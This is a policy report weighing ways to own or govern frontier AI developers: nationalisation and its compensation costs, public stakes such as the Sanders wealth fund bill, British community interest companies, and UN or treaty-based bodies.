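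The act could use eminent domain, the government's power to take private property for public use even if the owner refuses to sell. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution then requires "just compensation". Courts usually set this at market value, which is what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller on the date of the taking. They measure the owner's loss rather than the government's gain, so a model's usefulness to the army would not raise the price taxpayers pay.

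The government would probably have to compensate shareholders even if it called the seizure a tax. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a one-time 50 per cent tax on the stock of the largest AI companies, payable in shares. The Volokh Conspiracy argues that this would be a taking whatever Congress called it, and cites a case in which the Supreme Court found a taking when New York made a landlord give up a small part of a roof for a cable box. A law that took all the shares would be an even clearer taking.

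Taking only a copy of the weights might not save the government much money. The company would still have its own copy, but much of the value of secret weights lies in nobody else having them. The law on this is unsettled. xAI has argued that a California law takes its trade secrets without compensation by making it disclose information about its training data. Lawfare reports that a federal court refused in March to block the law because xAI had not shown that such general disclosures threatened any secrets, and that an appeal is pending. A developer forced to hand over its weights would have a much stronger claim.

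### What Anthropic would cost

Anthropic's roughly 13.7 billion shares were worth just over $1.7 trillion at the closing price on 4 December. The US government spent nearly $1.7 trillion on Social Security in the 2026 fiscal year, according to UA.News' *US budget deficit rises to nearly $2 trillion in fiscal year 2026*. Social Security, which mainly pays pensions, is the largest item in the federal budget. Defence cost $917 billion, according to Reuters' *US annual budget gap hits nearly $2 trillion, largest in 5 years*.

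The bill could be higher because employees and lenders have rights to shares that have not been issued yet. After Anthropic's first day of trading, The National valued it at $1.27 trillion on existing shares and $1.75 trillion "fully diluted", which also counts these rights. The higher figure implies about 18 billion shares.

| Share price | Existing shares | Fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| $73.85 (low on 25 November) | $1.0 trillion | $1.3 trillion |
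| $83 (offer price) | $1.1 trillion | $1.5 trillion |
| $126 (close on 4 December) | $1.7 trillion | $2.3 trillion |

Some holders would have to pay something to turn their rights into shares, so fair compensation would probably fall between the two columns. The valuation date matters even more, because the existing shares rose in value by about $700 billion between 25 November and 4 December, and a public debate about nationalisation would move the price again. Adding OpenAI at its November valuation of $1.25 trillion would bring the total to about $3 trillion, or 40 per cent of federal spending that year.

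The comparison with pensions is unfair in one respect, because the government pays for Social Security every year but would buy Anthropic only once. If it borrowed the $1.7 trillion at the roughly 3.4 per cent it now pays on its debt, it would pay just under $60 billion a year in interest. Anthropic made an operating loss last quarter, so for now taxpayers would have to cover the interest. The government would also take on the company's computing commitments.

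Building a rival might be much cheaper than buying Anthropic. Before its share offering, Anthropic had raised $141 billion in total, about a twelfth of what the government would now have to pay for it. A state could spend several times $141 billion on a public developer and still save money, if it could hire the people it needed and was willing to wait.

### Nationalisation in Britain

Britain's Parliament can nationalise a company by passing an act, and no British constitutional rule guarantees the owners full market value. Each act has set its own terms. When a Labour government nationalised aircraft makers and shipbuilders in 1977, it based compensation on estimated share values from the six months to February 1974, just before Labour came to power. Former owners complained to the European Court of Human Rights that they had received far too little, but the court sided with the government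 in *Lithgow v United Kingdom* (1986). It held that compensation should normally be reasonably related to a property's value, but that a state may pay less than the full market price when it has good public reasons. After Britain nationalised the failing bank Northern Rock in 2008, the valuer was required to assume that the bank had no state support, and decided that its shares were worth nothing. A collapsed AI company might be just as cheap to take over, although the state would then have to pay to keep it running. The obvious British target today is Google DeepMind, which is based in London, but its American parent could go on running the models from data centres elsewhere.

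## The case for giving the public a share in private AI companies

A government can also own part of an AI company and leave the rest with private shareholders. The public then gets some of the profit, and perhaps some of the votes, while the company continues to hire researchers and train models. In 2026, American politicians and AI companies proposed public stakes of 5 to 50 per cent.

### The Sanders bill

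Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* in the US Senate on 18 June 2026. Under his bill, every company with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI would issue new shares to the Treasury, for no money, until the Treasury held half of all its shares. Each company would have to create as many shares as it already has, which is about 13.7 billion for Anthropic. Someone who owned 10 per cent of a company would then own 5 per cent.

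The tax covers developers of frontier models as well as businesses in data centres, AI chips and advanced robotics. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to split off the AI part, so Alphabet would have to separate from Google DeepMind. This breadth partly explains why Sanders's Senate office, in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. At their November valuations, half of Anthropic and half of OpenAI would together be worth $1.5 trillion, a little over a fifth of that amount.

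The Treasury would also receive one free share for every share a company issued later, including those it gave to staff. Suppose a company worth $100 billion, half of it owned by the fund, raises $10 billion by selling new shares. The company is now worth $110 billion and the fund's half $55 billion, so the fund has gained $5 billion without investing anything. New investors won't pay $10 billion for less than $10 billion of stock, so the earlier private shareholders bear that $5 billion loss. Selling shares on these terms would be very expensive for a frontier developer, which would probably try to borrow instead.

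Seven commissioners would vote the fund's shares and put as many directors on each company's board as those shares allowed. The president would appoint the commissioners, with the Senate's consent, from lists drawn up by the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House. No more than four could belong to one party. They would serve five-year terms, and the president could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, although the Supreme Court has weakened such protections in recent years.

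The bill gives the commissioners five goals: worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. They do not include a high return for the public. The directors the commissioners chose could put these goals ahead of the company's profits, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

The Treasury would receive half of every class of stock. Taken literally, this would include new shares matching the special ones that Anthropic's founders and its Long-Term Benefit Trust hold. With exactly half the votes, the commission could block an ordinary shareholder resolution but could not pass one alone.

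Sanders wants the American people to be able to slow AI down, but one clause in his proposal would make that harder. It bars the commission from voting its shares in rival companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. The clause has an obvious antitrust purpose, since the commission would own half of each rival. But it could also prevent the commission from making Anthropic, OpenAI and Google delay their next models together, and each company would have a strong reason to resist delaying alone.

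In August the bill had no co-sponsors and was still with the Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, so Sanders would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both houses and Sanders plans several AI bills, according to McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026). However, President Trump can veto any bill they pass.

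### The collective-knowledge argument

Sanders argues that the public should share in the wealth from AI because the public's work went into making it. Developers trained their models, mostly without permission or payment, on books, songs, journalism, code and conversations produced by hundreds of millions of people. He therefore treats AI as a public resource, like oil under public land.

The comparison with oil has problems. Oil is gone once a company has pumped and sold it, whereas training a model on a novel doesn't use up the novel, though it may reduce the novelist's sales. Norway and Alaska also had rights over their oil before anyone drilled, while a recent novel belongs to its author or publisher, not to the public. Sanders's plan would give the writers with the strongest complaint no more than people who had never published anything.

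Even if the argument is sound, it mainly shows that AI companies owe people money, since a business usually pays its suppliers in money and only occasionally in shares. Congress could collect that money through licence fees or a tax on revenue. The argument also gives no reason to set the public's share at 50 per cent, when engineers, chips and investors' money also went into the models, or to make a chipmaker give up as much as the developer that copied the books.

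Stock would give the public a share of AI companies' value even when they have no profits to tax. Anthropic and OpenAI both made operating losses last quarter, so a tax on profits would have raised nothing from them, but their shares are already worth trillions of dollars. Sanders, in *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, calls the stock far more valuable than the profits. Shares also rise in value as a company's prospects improve, so the government doesn't have to guess now what AI will eventually earn.

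A government could get both advantages from shares without votes. The case for votes has to be that these companies make decisions affecting people who have no say in them, which would be true even if they trained their models entirely on licensed data. Sanders also proposes measures other than ownership. After the midterm elections, he called for a 5 per cent wealth tax on billionaires to fund payments of $3,000 a person to working-class families, in *Winning the Midterms Is Not Enough. Here's What We Must Do*.

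The argument also supports giving people outside the United States a share. Sanders says that AI rests on the knowledge of humanity, but his fund would pay only Americans. A Nigerian programmer whose code went into the training data would receive nothing. If the fund paid out 5 per cent of $7 trillion each year, each American would get about $1,030. Each person would get about $43 if the same money were shared among everyone in the world.

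One reply is that Congress can tax only the companies within its reach and answers to American voters. This explains why an American senator would write the bill that way, but it doesn't give Americans a better claim to the wealth. Congress could send part of the money abroad. Other countries can't simply copy the plan, because if two governments each took half of Anthropic, its investors would have nothing left.

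### OpenAI's 5 per cent and the Intel precedent

OpenAI prefers a much smaller public holding. In April 2026 it proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, as AP reported in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership* (2026). In July the Financial Times reported that the company had discussed giving the US government 5 per cent of its shares. That stake was then worth about $42.6 billion, and would be worth $62.5 billion at OpenAI's November valuation. Sam Altman wanted every leading American developer to contribute the same proportion to a fund modelled on Alaska's, according to *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company* (Tom's Hardware).

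The report appeared days after the government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) described the talks as very preliminary and pointed out that owning shares would give the government a financial interest in its decisions about whether to restrict a model's release.

In late September, Trump told TIME (2026) that he would not nationalise the frontier labs, but when the magazine asked about taking shares in them, he replied "I might" (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). Anthropic and the administration both denied having discussed a stake in the company. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a deal since.

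The United States also has no national fund to hold the shares. In February 2025, Trump ordered officials to produce a plan for one within 90 days, but they had released no details by June 2026, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026).

Trump likes to cite Intel, the American chipmaker, as a precedent. In August 2025 the government agreed to invest $8.9 billion in the company for a stake of about 10 per cent. Of that, $5.7 billion came from grants already awarded to Intel but not yet paid, and the rest came from the Secure Enclave programme, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Floats US Government Stake in NVIDIA* (2026). The government therefore got shares for money it had largely planned to give away. By May 2026 the stake was worth more than $50 billion, Malay Mail (2026) reported, and Trump said he should have asked for more.

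The government's success with Intel is weak evidence for buying into AI developers now. It bought Intel shares before they rose more than fivefold. A 5 per cent stake in Anthropic at $1.75 trillion would cost $87.5 billion, nearly ten times what the government put into Intel. A donated stake, which OpenAI suggests, would avoid that cost.

S. Yash Kalash has proposed a passive fund that would collect income from AI companies for the public without trying to run them. The fund would be ring-fenced to keep its money separate from ordinary government spending.

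### What each person would receive

Five per cent of Anthropic would be worth about $257 for each of the 340 million people in the United States. The government could pay that out only once, by selling the shares. A fund meant to last can pay out only a small part of its value each year. Norway uses a limit of about 3 per cent, and Sanders would use 5 per cent.

| Public holding | Value | Value per resident | Yearly payment at 3% | Yearly payment at 5% |
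|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of Anthropic | $87.5 billion | $257 | $8 | $13 |
| 50% of Anthropic | $875 billion | $2,574 | $77 | $129 |
| Sanders's whole fund | $7 trillion | $20,588 | $618 | $1,029 |

A half stake in Anthropic, one of the most valuable companies in the world, would pay each American $77 a year at Norway's payout rate. Sanders's promise of more than $1,000 depends on also owning half of many other companies and paying out at a higher rate.

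The fund might struggle to raise the cash for these payments. The bill bars payments that would require the fund to sell shares, so the money would have to come from dividends. For the fund to receive 5 per cent of its value, the companies would have to pay all their shareholders 5 per cent, or about $700 billion a year. Anthropic would have to pay $87.5 billion of that, which is more than its annual revenue of $81 billion at October's rate. If the companies paid less, Americans would get smaller cheques, unless the commission chose to sell shares and give up its half.

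Sanders told AP that the public would lose no money even if the AI bubble burst. Taxpayers would have paid nothing for the shares, and his bill bars the fund from bailing out a failing AI company. But the yearly payments would fall along with the share prices, and the government could owe enormous compensation if the courts treated the tax as a taking of private property.

### Silent and voting stakes

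A silent stake gives the public income but no say in what the company does. Investors object to it less, because the same people stay in charge. The government's stake in Intel is close to this model, because it came without a seat on the board, according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. At Anthropic, even 5 per cent of the ordinary voting shares would give the public little say, since the founders can outvote everyone else.

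A small, passive stake might still be useful in court. A fund with 5 per cent of OpenAI or Anthropic would own enough to sue the directors for neglecting the company's public purpose, unless it had waived that right in return for the shares. The directors would probably win most of these cases, but the fund could at least bring them on the public's behalf.

Voting shares offer more control but somewhat less income. If the commission made a company hold back a profitable model for another six months of tests, the company would earn less and so would the public. Investors who expected more decisions like this would pay less for the shares. Safety may be worth that loss, but Sanders promises both restraint and large cheques without saying how much of one he would give up for the other. People who had come to depend on the cheques might also turn against a commission that slowed the companies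 down.

Governments can also get control without a large claim on profits. In 2025 the US government took a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto some corporate decisions, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. If the main concern is what an AI company might do, a similar veto over dangerous releases would address it more directly than owning half the stock. The veto would raise no money for the public, and its effectiveness would depend on how well officials used it.

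A government's influence over a company can also extend beyond its shareholding. Before the US government had a stake in Intel, Trump called for the company's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign. Tan agreed to the stake days later.

### How Norway and Alaska limit political use

Sanders cites Norway's and Alaska's oil funds as models. Norway limits its politicians to spending about 3 per cent of its fund each year, so they cannot use up the capital to win an election. The fund also invests only outside Norway and may not hold more than 10 per cent of any company's voting shares. Norwegian ministers therefore don't regulate the companies it invests in, and the fund never controls one. Even with these limits, politicians and the public argue about which companies are ethical enough for the fund to own shares in, as Reason points out.

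An American AI fund of the kind Sanders wants would break both of Norway's rules on shareholdings, because it would own domestic companies and hold half of each. His bill does borrow the idea of a yearly spending limit, and it adds other safeguards. Commissioners could not own shares in the AI companies or work for one within five years of leaving, and they would have to publish their votes every quarter. These rules would make corruption harder but would not keep politics out, because the commissioners' job would be to pursue political goals such as worker welfare.

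Alaska's constitution protects the capital of its fund, now about $89 billion, but legislators decide how much of the earnings to pay out. The yearly dividend was $3,284 a person in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. These figures come from Sanders's bill. Alaska has protected the capital much better than it has kept payments steady, and a national fund would likely have the same result if Congress had to approve its payments every year.

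### Objections from free-market critics

Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, compares a government that owns shares in private companies to a referee with a stake in the teams. Such a government might favour the companies it part-owns over their competitors. Altman's plan would partly address this by taking the same percentage stake in every leading developer, but the government could still favour those developers over a newcomer outside the fund.

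DeHaven also complains that the Trump administration has built up stakes in 41 companies without asking Congress. He told CBS News that he expects the new Democratic Congress to investigate the stakes. This is a good objection to how Trump acquired the shares, but it doesn't apply to a fund that Congress creates. Sanders's bill would at least set by law who votes the shares and where the money goes.

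Reason magazine warns that a huge public fund tempts those in power to misuse it. It cites Russia, which has drained its wealth fund to pay for the war in Ukraine, and Iran, which has used its own to finance armed groups, but concedes that an American fund would be unlikely to go that far. Norway shows that a democracy can run a very large fund honestly, but it had written strict rules and did not need to use its shares to steer companies at home.

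Other analysts told The Center Square that taking half of the companies would put American AI at a disadvantage and drive it abroad. Sanders anticipated that companies might move their registration overseas. They would still owe the tax if their old shareholders kept more than half of the stock, or if their managers and a substantial part of their business stayed in the United States. But these rules wouldn't stop researchers from leaving to start a new company in London or Abu Dhabi, where investors could fund it without giving the US Treasury a free share for each one they bought. With a 5 per cent public stake, researchers would have much less reason to leave.

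## The case for a community interest company, and how one works

State ownership and public stakes that carry votes give politicians power over an AI system, while investor ownership gives it to founders and shareholders. A community interest company (CIC), a British type of company with an asset lock, offers a way to keep that power from all of them.

A CIC's directors don't depend on a finance ministry for their budget or on a minister for approval of their plans. If the company has no shares, investors can't buy control of it either. Unlike the shareholders of a public benefit corporation, the members of a CIC can never turn it into an ordinary company, even if they would profit greatly from it. DeepMind's founders once hoped for a similar structure, which they called a "global interest company".

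Setting up a CIC is quick and cheap, and requires no new act of Parliament or treaty. Registering one online has cost £115 since February 2026, according to *Update regarding Companies house fee changes* (2025). An existing company can also convert if its members vote for it. In the year to March 2025, 120 companies did so, according to the annual report of the Regulator of Community Interest Companies (2025).

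### The community interest test

Parliament created community interest companies in the *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004*. To become and remain one, a company has to show that "a reasonable person might consider" that its activities benefit the community. The word "might" makes the test easy to pass. Reasonable people disagree about whether training more powerful AI helps or endangers humanity, but a developer could pass as long as the hopeful view was reasonable.

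The community can be a section of the public anywhere in the world. The Regulator's *Community Interest Companies Guidance*, updated in April 2025, also accepts the population as a whole. It rules out groups such as "my family" or the regular drinkers of one brand of beer. A company that benefits only one employer's staff does not qualify either.

Political parties, political campaigning organisations and their subsidiaries cannot be CICs. Under *The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005*, promoting or opposing a change in the law, in Britain or elsewhere, does not count as benefiting the community. A group that existed to campaign for a ban on dangerous AI would therefore fail the test. A developer that trained models and occasionally argued for safety laws would probably pass because of its other work.

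A CIC cannot be a charity, even if all its aims are charitable. It gives up charities' tax advantages and in return gets more freedom to trade and to pay its directors.

### What investors and lenders can earn

The founders must choose at the start between a company limited by guarantee, which has no shares, and a company limited by shares, because they cannot switch later. According to the Regulator's guidance, grant-makers tend to prefer the guarantee form, in which each member promises to contribute a fixed sum, usually £1, if the company is wound up.

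A CIC with shares can pay dividends to private investors if its articles (its constitution) allow this and its members approve each dividend. In total, these dividends cannot exceed 35 per cent of the company's distributable profits. If a CIC had £100 million in distributable profits, its private shareholders could receive up to £35 million, and the rest would stay in the company or go to the community. The cap does not apply to dividends for a charity or another CIC that the articles name or the Regulator approves, so such a charity could receive all the distributable profits if it owned every share.

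Investors also lose most of the gain from growth. If the company buys back their shares or closes, it can pay them only what it originally received for the shares, plus any dividend it still owes. Singapore's GIC more than tripled its money in Anthropic, at least on paper. From a CIC, it could have got back only the roughly $4.5 billion it put in, plus capped dividends, which a loss-making company doesn't pay. GIC could have sold its shares, but the buyer would have faced the same limits. Few investors would fund a frontier developer on those terms.

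Lenders have more freedom. A CIC can pay normal commercial interest without a special limit. If the interest depends on the company's performance, it is capped at 20 per cent a year of the average amount outstanding. On a £100 million loan with interest tied to revenue, a lender could earn up to £20 million a year, which is a generous return if the company survives.

### The asset lock and the ways out

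A CIC can transfer an asset to someone else only in one of four ways:

1. It sells the asset for its full market value.
2. It gives the asset to an "asset-locked body" named in its articles. This can be another CIC, a charity, certain registered societies or a foreign equivalent.
3. It gives the asset to a different asset-locked body with the Regulator's consent.
4. It transfers the asset for the benefit of the community.

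The first route matters most for an AI developer. The asset lock protects the value of a CIC's model weights but does not control who acquires them, so the CIC could sell them to Google if Google paid what they were worth and the money stayed in the company.

Giving the weights away might be harder than selling them. If publishing them online counts as a transfer of an asset, the company would have to use the fourth route, for which the guidance requires the Regulator's approval.

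The members cannot vote to remove the lock, because any article that conflicts with it has no legal effect. They can close the company or, with the agreement of the charity authorities, turn it into a charity. In a company without shares, 15 per cent of the members can apply to a court within 28 days to cancel the conversion, provided they did not vote for it. A CIC cannot convert while it has a director or manager whom the Regulator appointed, so a badly run company cannot escape supervision by becoming a charity.

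The company's specific purpose is less secure than its assets. Members can change its stated activities by special resolution, which takes a three-quarters majority, if they involve the Regulator and the company still passes the community interest test. A company that began by making free medical AI models could switch to selling office software and funding youth clubs. Ministers can also change the detailed rules on dividends and asset transfers if both Houses of Parliament agree.

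### The Regulator's powers

Each year the directors must file a public report on what the company did for its community, how it consulted the people affected, what it paid its directors and what dividends it declared. A public benefit corporation has to report only once every two years.

The Regulator can act against a company if there is misconduct or mismanagement, if its property needs protection, or if it fails the community interest test or stops pursuing its community purpose. The Regulator can appoint a director whom the company cannot dismiss, remove a director, or suspend one for up to a year. It can also appoint a manager to take over the directors' work, block particular payments and deals, and sue in the company's name.

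The Regulator can even take away the company's property. The Official Property Holder, a member of the Regulator's staff in Cardiff, then holds it as a trustee. For an AI developer, that property could include the model weights. A director can appeal to the High Court against removal, and the company can appeal against most other orders to a separate Appeal Officer. The Act requires the Regulator to use these powers only as far as necessary to maintain confidence in CICs.

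In practice the Regulator hardly uses its powers. It received 36 complaints in the year to March 2025 and opened no formal investigations. Preston (2026), in *We need pumped up CICs regulation, not a watered-down watchdog*, reports that earlier years were the same. Preston adds that the Regulator is also the chief executive of Companies House, the national company register, with nine colleagues to help. The Fundraising Regulator received 73 complaints about CICs in a year, so Preston suspects that most people don't know the CIC Regulator exists. If the CIC Regulator sues in a company's name, it must pay the company's legal costs, and a single case against a large technology firm could cost more than the £380,212 the office spent in 2024–25.

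The government plans to merge the Regulator's work fully into Companies House. Madders (2025), then a business minister, told Parliament that no direct savings were expected.

More than 42,000 companies now use the form, according to a February letter from Anderson (2026), a government spokesperson in the House of Lords. Most are small. ICAEW's *Community Interest Companies (CICs)* (2018), a helpsheet from the accountants' institute reviewed in 2019, puts about 75 per cent in the "small" category for company accounts. The four examples in the Regulator's latest annual report are a repair café in Market Harborough, a network of outdoor swimming groups for people with mental health problems, and two projects for young people. A light-touch regulator may be enough for organisations like these but not for a company that owns a powerful AI system.

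### Forming an AI developer as a CIC

Suppose some researchers in Leeds want to build AI models for public benefit through a new company, Lantern AI CIC.

They first describe the community Lantern is meant to benefit. They could choose all of humanity, which fits their ambitions, or a narrower group such as National Health Service patients. Choosing humanity gives them more freedom but makes the purpose much harder to enforce, because almost anything Lantern did might benefit somebody. If they chose NHS patients, the Regulator could at least ask what those patients had received.

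They choose the guarantee form, so Lantern will pay no dividends and, on Hansmann's definition, has no owner.

Next they decide who the members are. This is the most important choice on the form, because the members can normally elect and dismiss the directors. If the founders made themselves the only members, Lantern would be independent of ministers and investors but answerable to almost nobody else. They could instead invite twelve organisations to be members, including universities, trade unions and patients' groups, and any nine of them could together change the articles. CIC law doesn't require the company to give its community a vote. Lantern has to report on how it consulted people, but a newsletter or a website with a feedback form could be enough.

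The founders also name a medical research charity as the asset-locked body that would inherit what is left if Lantern closes. According to the Regulator of Community Interest Companies' *Asset-locked body* (2019), a company does not have to tell the body it has named, although doing so would be a courtesy. A charity could therefore inherit a powerful AI model without having agreed to look after one.

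Finally, they send the documents and the fee to Companies House, which passes the application to the Regulator. If the Regulator is satisfied, Lantern receives a certificate that is conclusive proof of its status. If not, the founders can appeal.

Suppose Lantern closes ten years later with £40 million in cash, £10 million of debts and the weights of its best model. It pays its debts, and the charity receives the remaining £30 million and the weights. The charity would need computers and engineers to run the model. It could instead sell the weights, subject to charity law.

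If the debts were £60 million, whoever was winding up the company would have to sell the weights to help pay them, because the asset lock does not protect a CIC from its creditors. The highest bidder might be one of the large AI companies that Lantern's founders had wanted to compete with. In either case, anyone who had already downloaded the model would still have a copy.

### CommonAI

One CIC, CommonAI, already works on AI in Cambridge. It runs a club in which start-ups, larger companies, engineers, academics and investors solve technical problems together, according to Mishcon de Reya's *CommonAI* (2026), an account by the company's lawyers. The company's backers are the investment firm Anthemis and a group of Cambridge technologists, including the computer scientist Andy Hopper.

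The club has two programmes. The Scaling Inference Lab develops software, networking and hardware to make AI cheaper to run. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British government funding body, has given the lab an initial £16 million as part of a £50 million commitment. The High Assurance programme works on AI for uses where mistakes would have serious consequences. Neither programme aims to train a frontier model. £16 million would have paid for less than half a day of Anthropic's computing in the first half of 2026.

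Members can use the club's technology in their own commercial products, and some of it becomes open source after a set period. The CIC therefore owns the shared tools, while private companies own and profit from much of what they build with those tools. Members access AI chips through a separate company, CommonAI Compute Ltd.

Setting this up took much more than filing a £115 form. More than 25 of the firm's lawyers have worked on the project, partly because CommonAI wanted to take public and private money without losing its independence. A frontier developer would need at least as much legal work, so quick registration is less of an advantage than it seems.

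The same firm worked with another Cambridge CIC, lowRISC, on OpenTitan, an open-source security chip now used in Chromebook laptops. OpenTitan is better evidence for CICs than CommonAI's plans, because it shows that a CIC can lead difficult engineering work to a product that large companies use. However, designing a chip with partners is a much smaller job than training and running a frontier AI system.

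### Guarantee companies and purpose trusts

Soon after OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023, Adrian Tate and Christian Stadler proposed in an article for Warwick Business School that AI developers become companies limited by guarantee, which have members instead of shareholders. They argued that shareholders can bias a company's decisions or sell it to a hostile buyer, and that having no shares removes that danger. Their examples were the health insurer Bupa and the n2 Group, which owns the mathematical software company that Tate runs. They accepted that people might try to influence the members, and suggested admitting only people with experience of governance or community work.

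An ordinary guarantee company has no statutory asset lock, so its members could later rewrite any protection in its articles. Forming it as a CIC would fix that, but it would still be hard to raise money. Tate and Stadler expect most investment in AI to come from the private sector, yet they recommend a company with no shares to sell. The crisis they were responding to is also awkward for their argument, because OpenAI's nonprofit board gave way to the staff even though it had no shareholders of its own.

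*Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes*, published in the socialist magazine Jacobin in August 2026, argues for purpose trusts, in which trustees hold property to further a stated aim instead of enriching particular people. Like Sanders, it argues for taking AI away from wealthy investors, but it argues that a large government stake is unlikely to produce good results while the very rich have so much political influence. Several trusts could each put a different priority first, such as medical research or protecting jobs, whereas a single national fund would have to choose between them.

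Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is already a purpose trust, although it elects directors and doesn't own the company. A trust that owned a developer outright would have far more power, and much would depend on who chose its trustees. Unless the present shareholders gave up their shares, someone would have to buy them for the trust, or a government would have to take them and face the same dispute over compensation as in a nationalisation.

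## The case for placing the system under the United Nations

A British community interest company would answer to a regulator in Cardiff, and an American national laboratory would answer to Congress, even if their AI affected people everywhere. The United Nations has 193 member states, so nearly everyone in the world would have a government represented in the body that controlled the system.

One argument for UN control is fairness. Countries without a frontier developer still face cyberattacks, lost jobs and accidents from other countries' AI. In *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a working paper for the UN's own university, Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) point out that these countries are fully exposed to the risks without the direct benefits that the United States gets. They expect well-informed governments in these countries to be more cautious. Few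 of these governments have much say now. In *Silicon Sovereigns*, Chesterman (2026) cites a UN advisory body that examined some of the most prominent international efforts to govern AI. The seven rich democracies of the G7 had joined all of them, while more than 100 states had joined none.

Placing the system under the United Nations could also improve security. The United States and China each have a reason to race if they expect the other to gain a decisive lead in AI. Each would have less to fear from a system that all countries controlled jointly, because neither could use it against the other without the consent of many governments. But this only helps if each also believes that the other has no secret project of its own.

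### Ownership or oversight

Most people who want the UN involved in AI do not ask for it to own anything. The most detailed plan for a single global owner is a treaty organisation with a worldwide monopoly on developing advanced AI. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes that member states make cloud-computing providers block any other training run above about 10²⁴ calculations, and restrict exports of AI chips to countries that do not join.

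MAGIC would work in a very secure facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and would build more capable models only after showing that its existing ones were safe. It would begin with narrow systems for problems such as curing cancer, because sharing a scientific result with one more country costs almost nothing. If it later built safe general-purpose systems, the members would divide the profits equitably.

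The plan does not make MAGIC a UN body, set out its voting rules or address whether states would agree to the ban. Companies have since trained many models above the plan's computing limit, so MAGIC would now have to shut down or take over a large industry.

Hausenloy and Dennis were much more modest in their UN working paper, which came out only weeks earlier. They concluded that a joint laboratory with a monopoly would probably fall short, because the leading developers are private companies with little incentive to work together and the plan would need the consent of the United States. They proposed an oversight role instead, in which the UN would build agreement on norms and rely on its "moral authority, not technical proficiency".

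*AI and Catastrophic Risk* (Bengio, 2023), an essay in the Journal of Democracy, falls between the two. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, wants a network of nonprofit laboratories to build AI that could defend people against "rogue" systems with harmful goals. Democratic governments would provide most of the money, but the laboratories would be independent of them. An umbrella organisation would coordinate the work, set safety standards and perhaps pool the computers. Bengio would link this organisation to a global institution such as the UN, to stop a few rich countries from keeping all the power. The UN would not own the laboratories or their models, and on Hansmann's definition they would have no owner at all.

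Bengio's reasons for wanting several laboratories also count against MAGIC. If one laboratory lost control of its AI, or its country stopped being a democracy, the others would have systems of similar strength to respond with. No other laboratory would have a system as strong as MAGIC's. One careful laboratory is safer than ten if the greater danger is that any advanced laboratory might cause a catastrophe by accident, but ten are safer if the main worry is that somebody will abuse a monopoly.

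In a later essay, *Advanced AI as a Global Public Good and a Global Risk*, Bengio (2025) argues for managing the most powerful AI as a global public good. Governments could do that through rules, without owning the AI.

Some campaigners go further. *Harnessing AI Risk* (Guerreschi) proposes an intergovernmental Global AI Lab that would seek worldwide supremacy in safe AI, and a second organisation to enforce a ban on dangerous development elsewhere. People closer to the UN have been more careful. *AGI Governance and the United Nations* (Glenn, 2025) presents a report to the General Assembly from an expert panel that included Bengio and worked for a council of the Assembly's former presidents. The panel recommended studying the feasibility of a new UN agency for AGI, rather than creating one.

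### What "under the UN" could mean in law

The General Assembly or the Security Council could create an AI developer as a subsidiary body by passing a resolution. States could also found a new organisation by treaty. They could then make it a specialised agency, which has its own members and budget but a formal agreement with the UN, or link it to the UN more loosely.

| Legal form | Example | Who votes | Who pays | Who appoints the head |
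|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly body | UNICEF, the children's fund | All UN members, one vote each, in the Assembly | Governments and donors, voluntarily | The Secretary-General, after consulting the board |
| Security Council body | UNMOVIC, the former weapons inspectorate for Iraq | 15 states, five of them with a veto | Iraq, from its oil sales | The Secretary-General, with the Council's approval |
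| Specialised agency | World Health Organization | Its members, one vote each | Members' dues and donations | Its members |
| Specialised agency with shares | World Bank | Its members, largely according to their shares | Members' capital and borrowing | Its executive directors |
| Separate treaty body | International Atomic Energy Agency | Its members, with many decisions left to a 35-state board | Members' dues and donations | The board, with the members' approval |

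No state has a veto in the General Assembly, where budgets and other important questions need a two-thirds majority. The Assembly could therefore set up an AI developer against the wishes of the United States or China. But except on the UN's internal business, the Assembly can only make recommendations to states, so it could not order either country to hand over model weights or close a competing laboratory. The permanent members of the Security Council also have some indirect influence over the Assembly's bodies, because they can veto candidates for Secretary-General.

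The Security Council can give binding orders to every member state once it finds a threat to peace. In principle, it could ban private frontier AI development and give the work to a UN body. Any of the five permanent members (the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France) could veto this. If the Council created such a body with no end date, any of the five could later veto a resolution to close it or change its powers.

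A treaty can set whatever voting rules its members accept. The World Bank comes closest to ordinary ownership, because governments hold shares in it, although they receive no dividends. The United States has about 16 per cent of the votes in the Bank's main lending arm. Amending that arm's founding articles takes 85 per cent of the votes, so the United States can block any amendment.

Governments have paid in only a small part of the Bank's capital, but their promise to provide the rest if needed lets it borrow cheaply from private investors. An AI agency could raise money the same way. It would have to repay the loans, though, probably by selling its services, and would then face some of the commercial pressure its founders had wanted to avoid.

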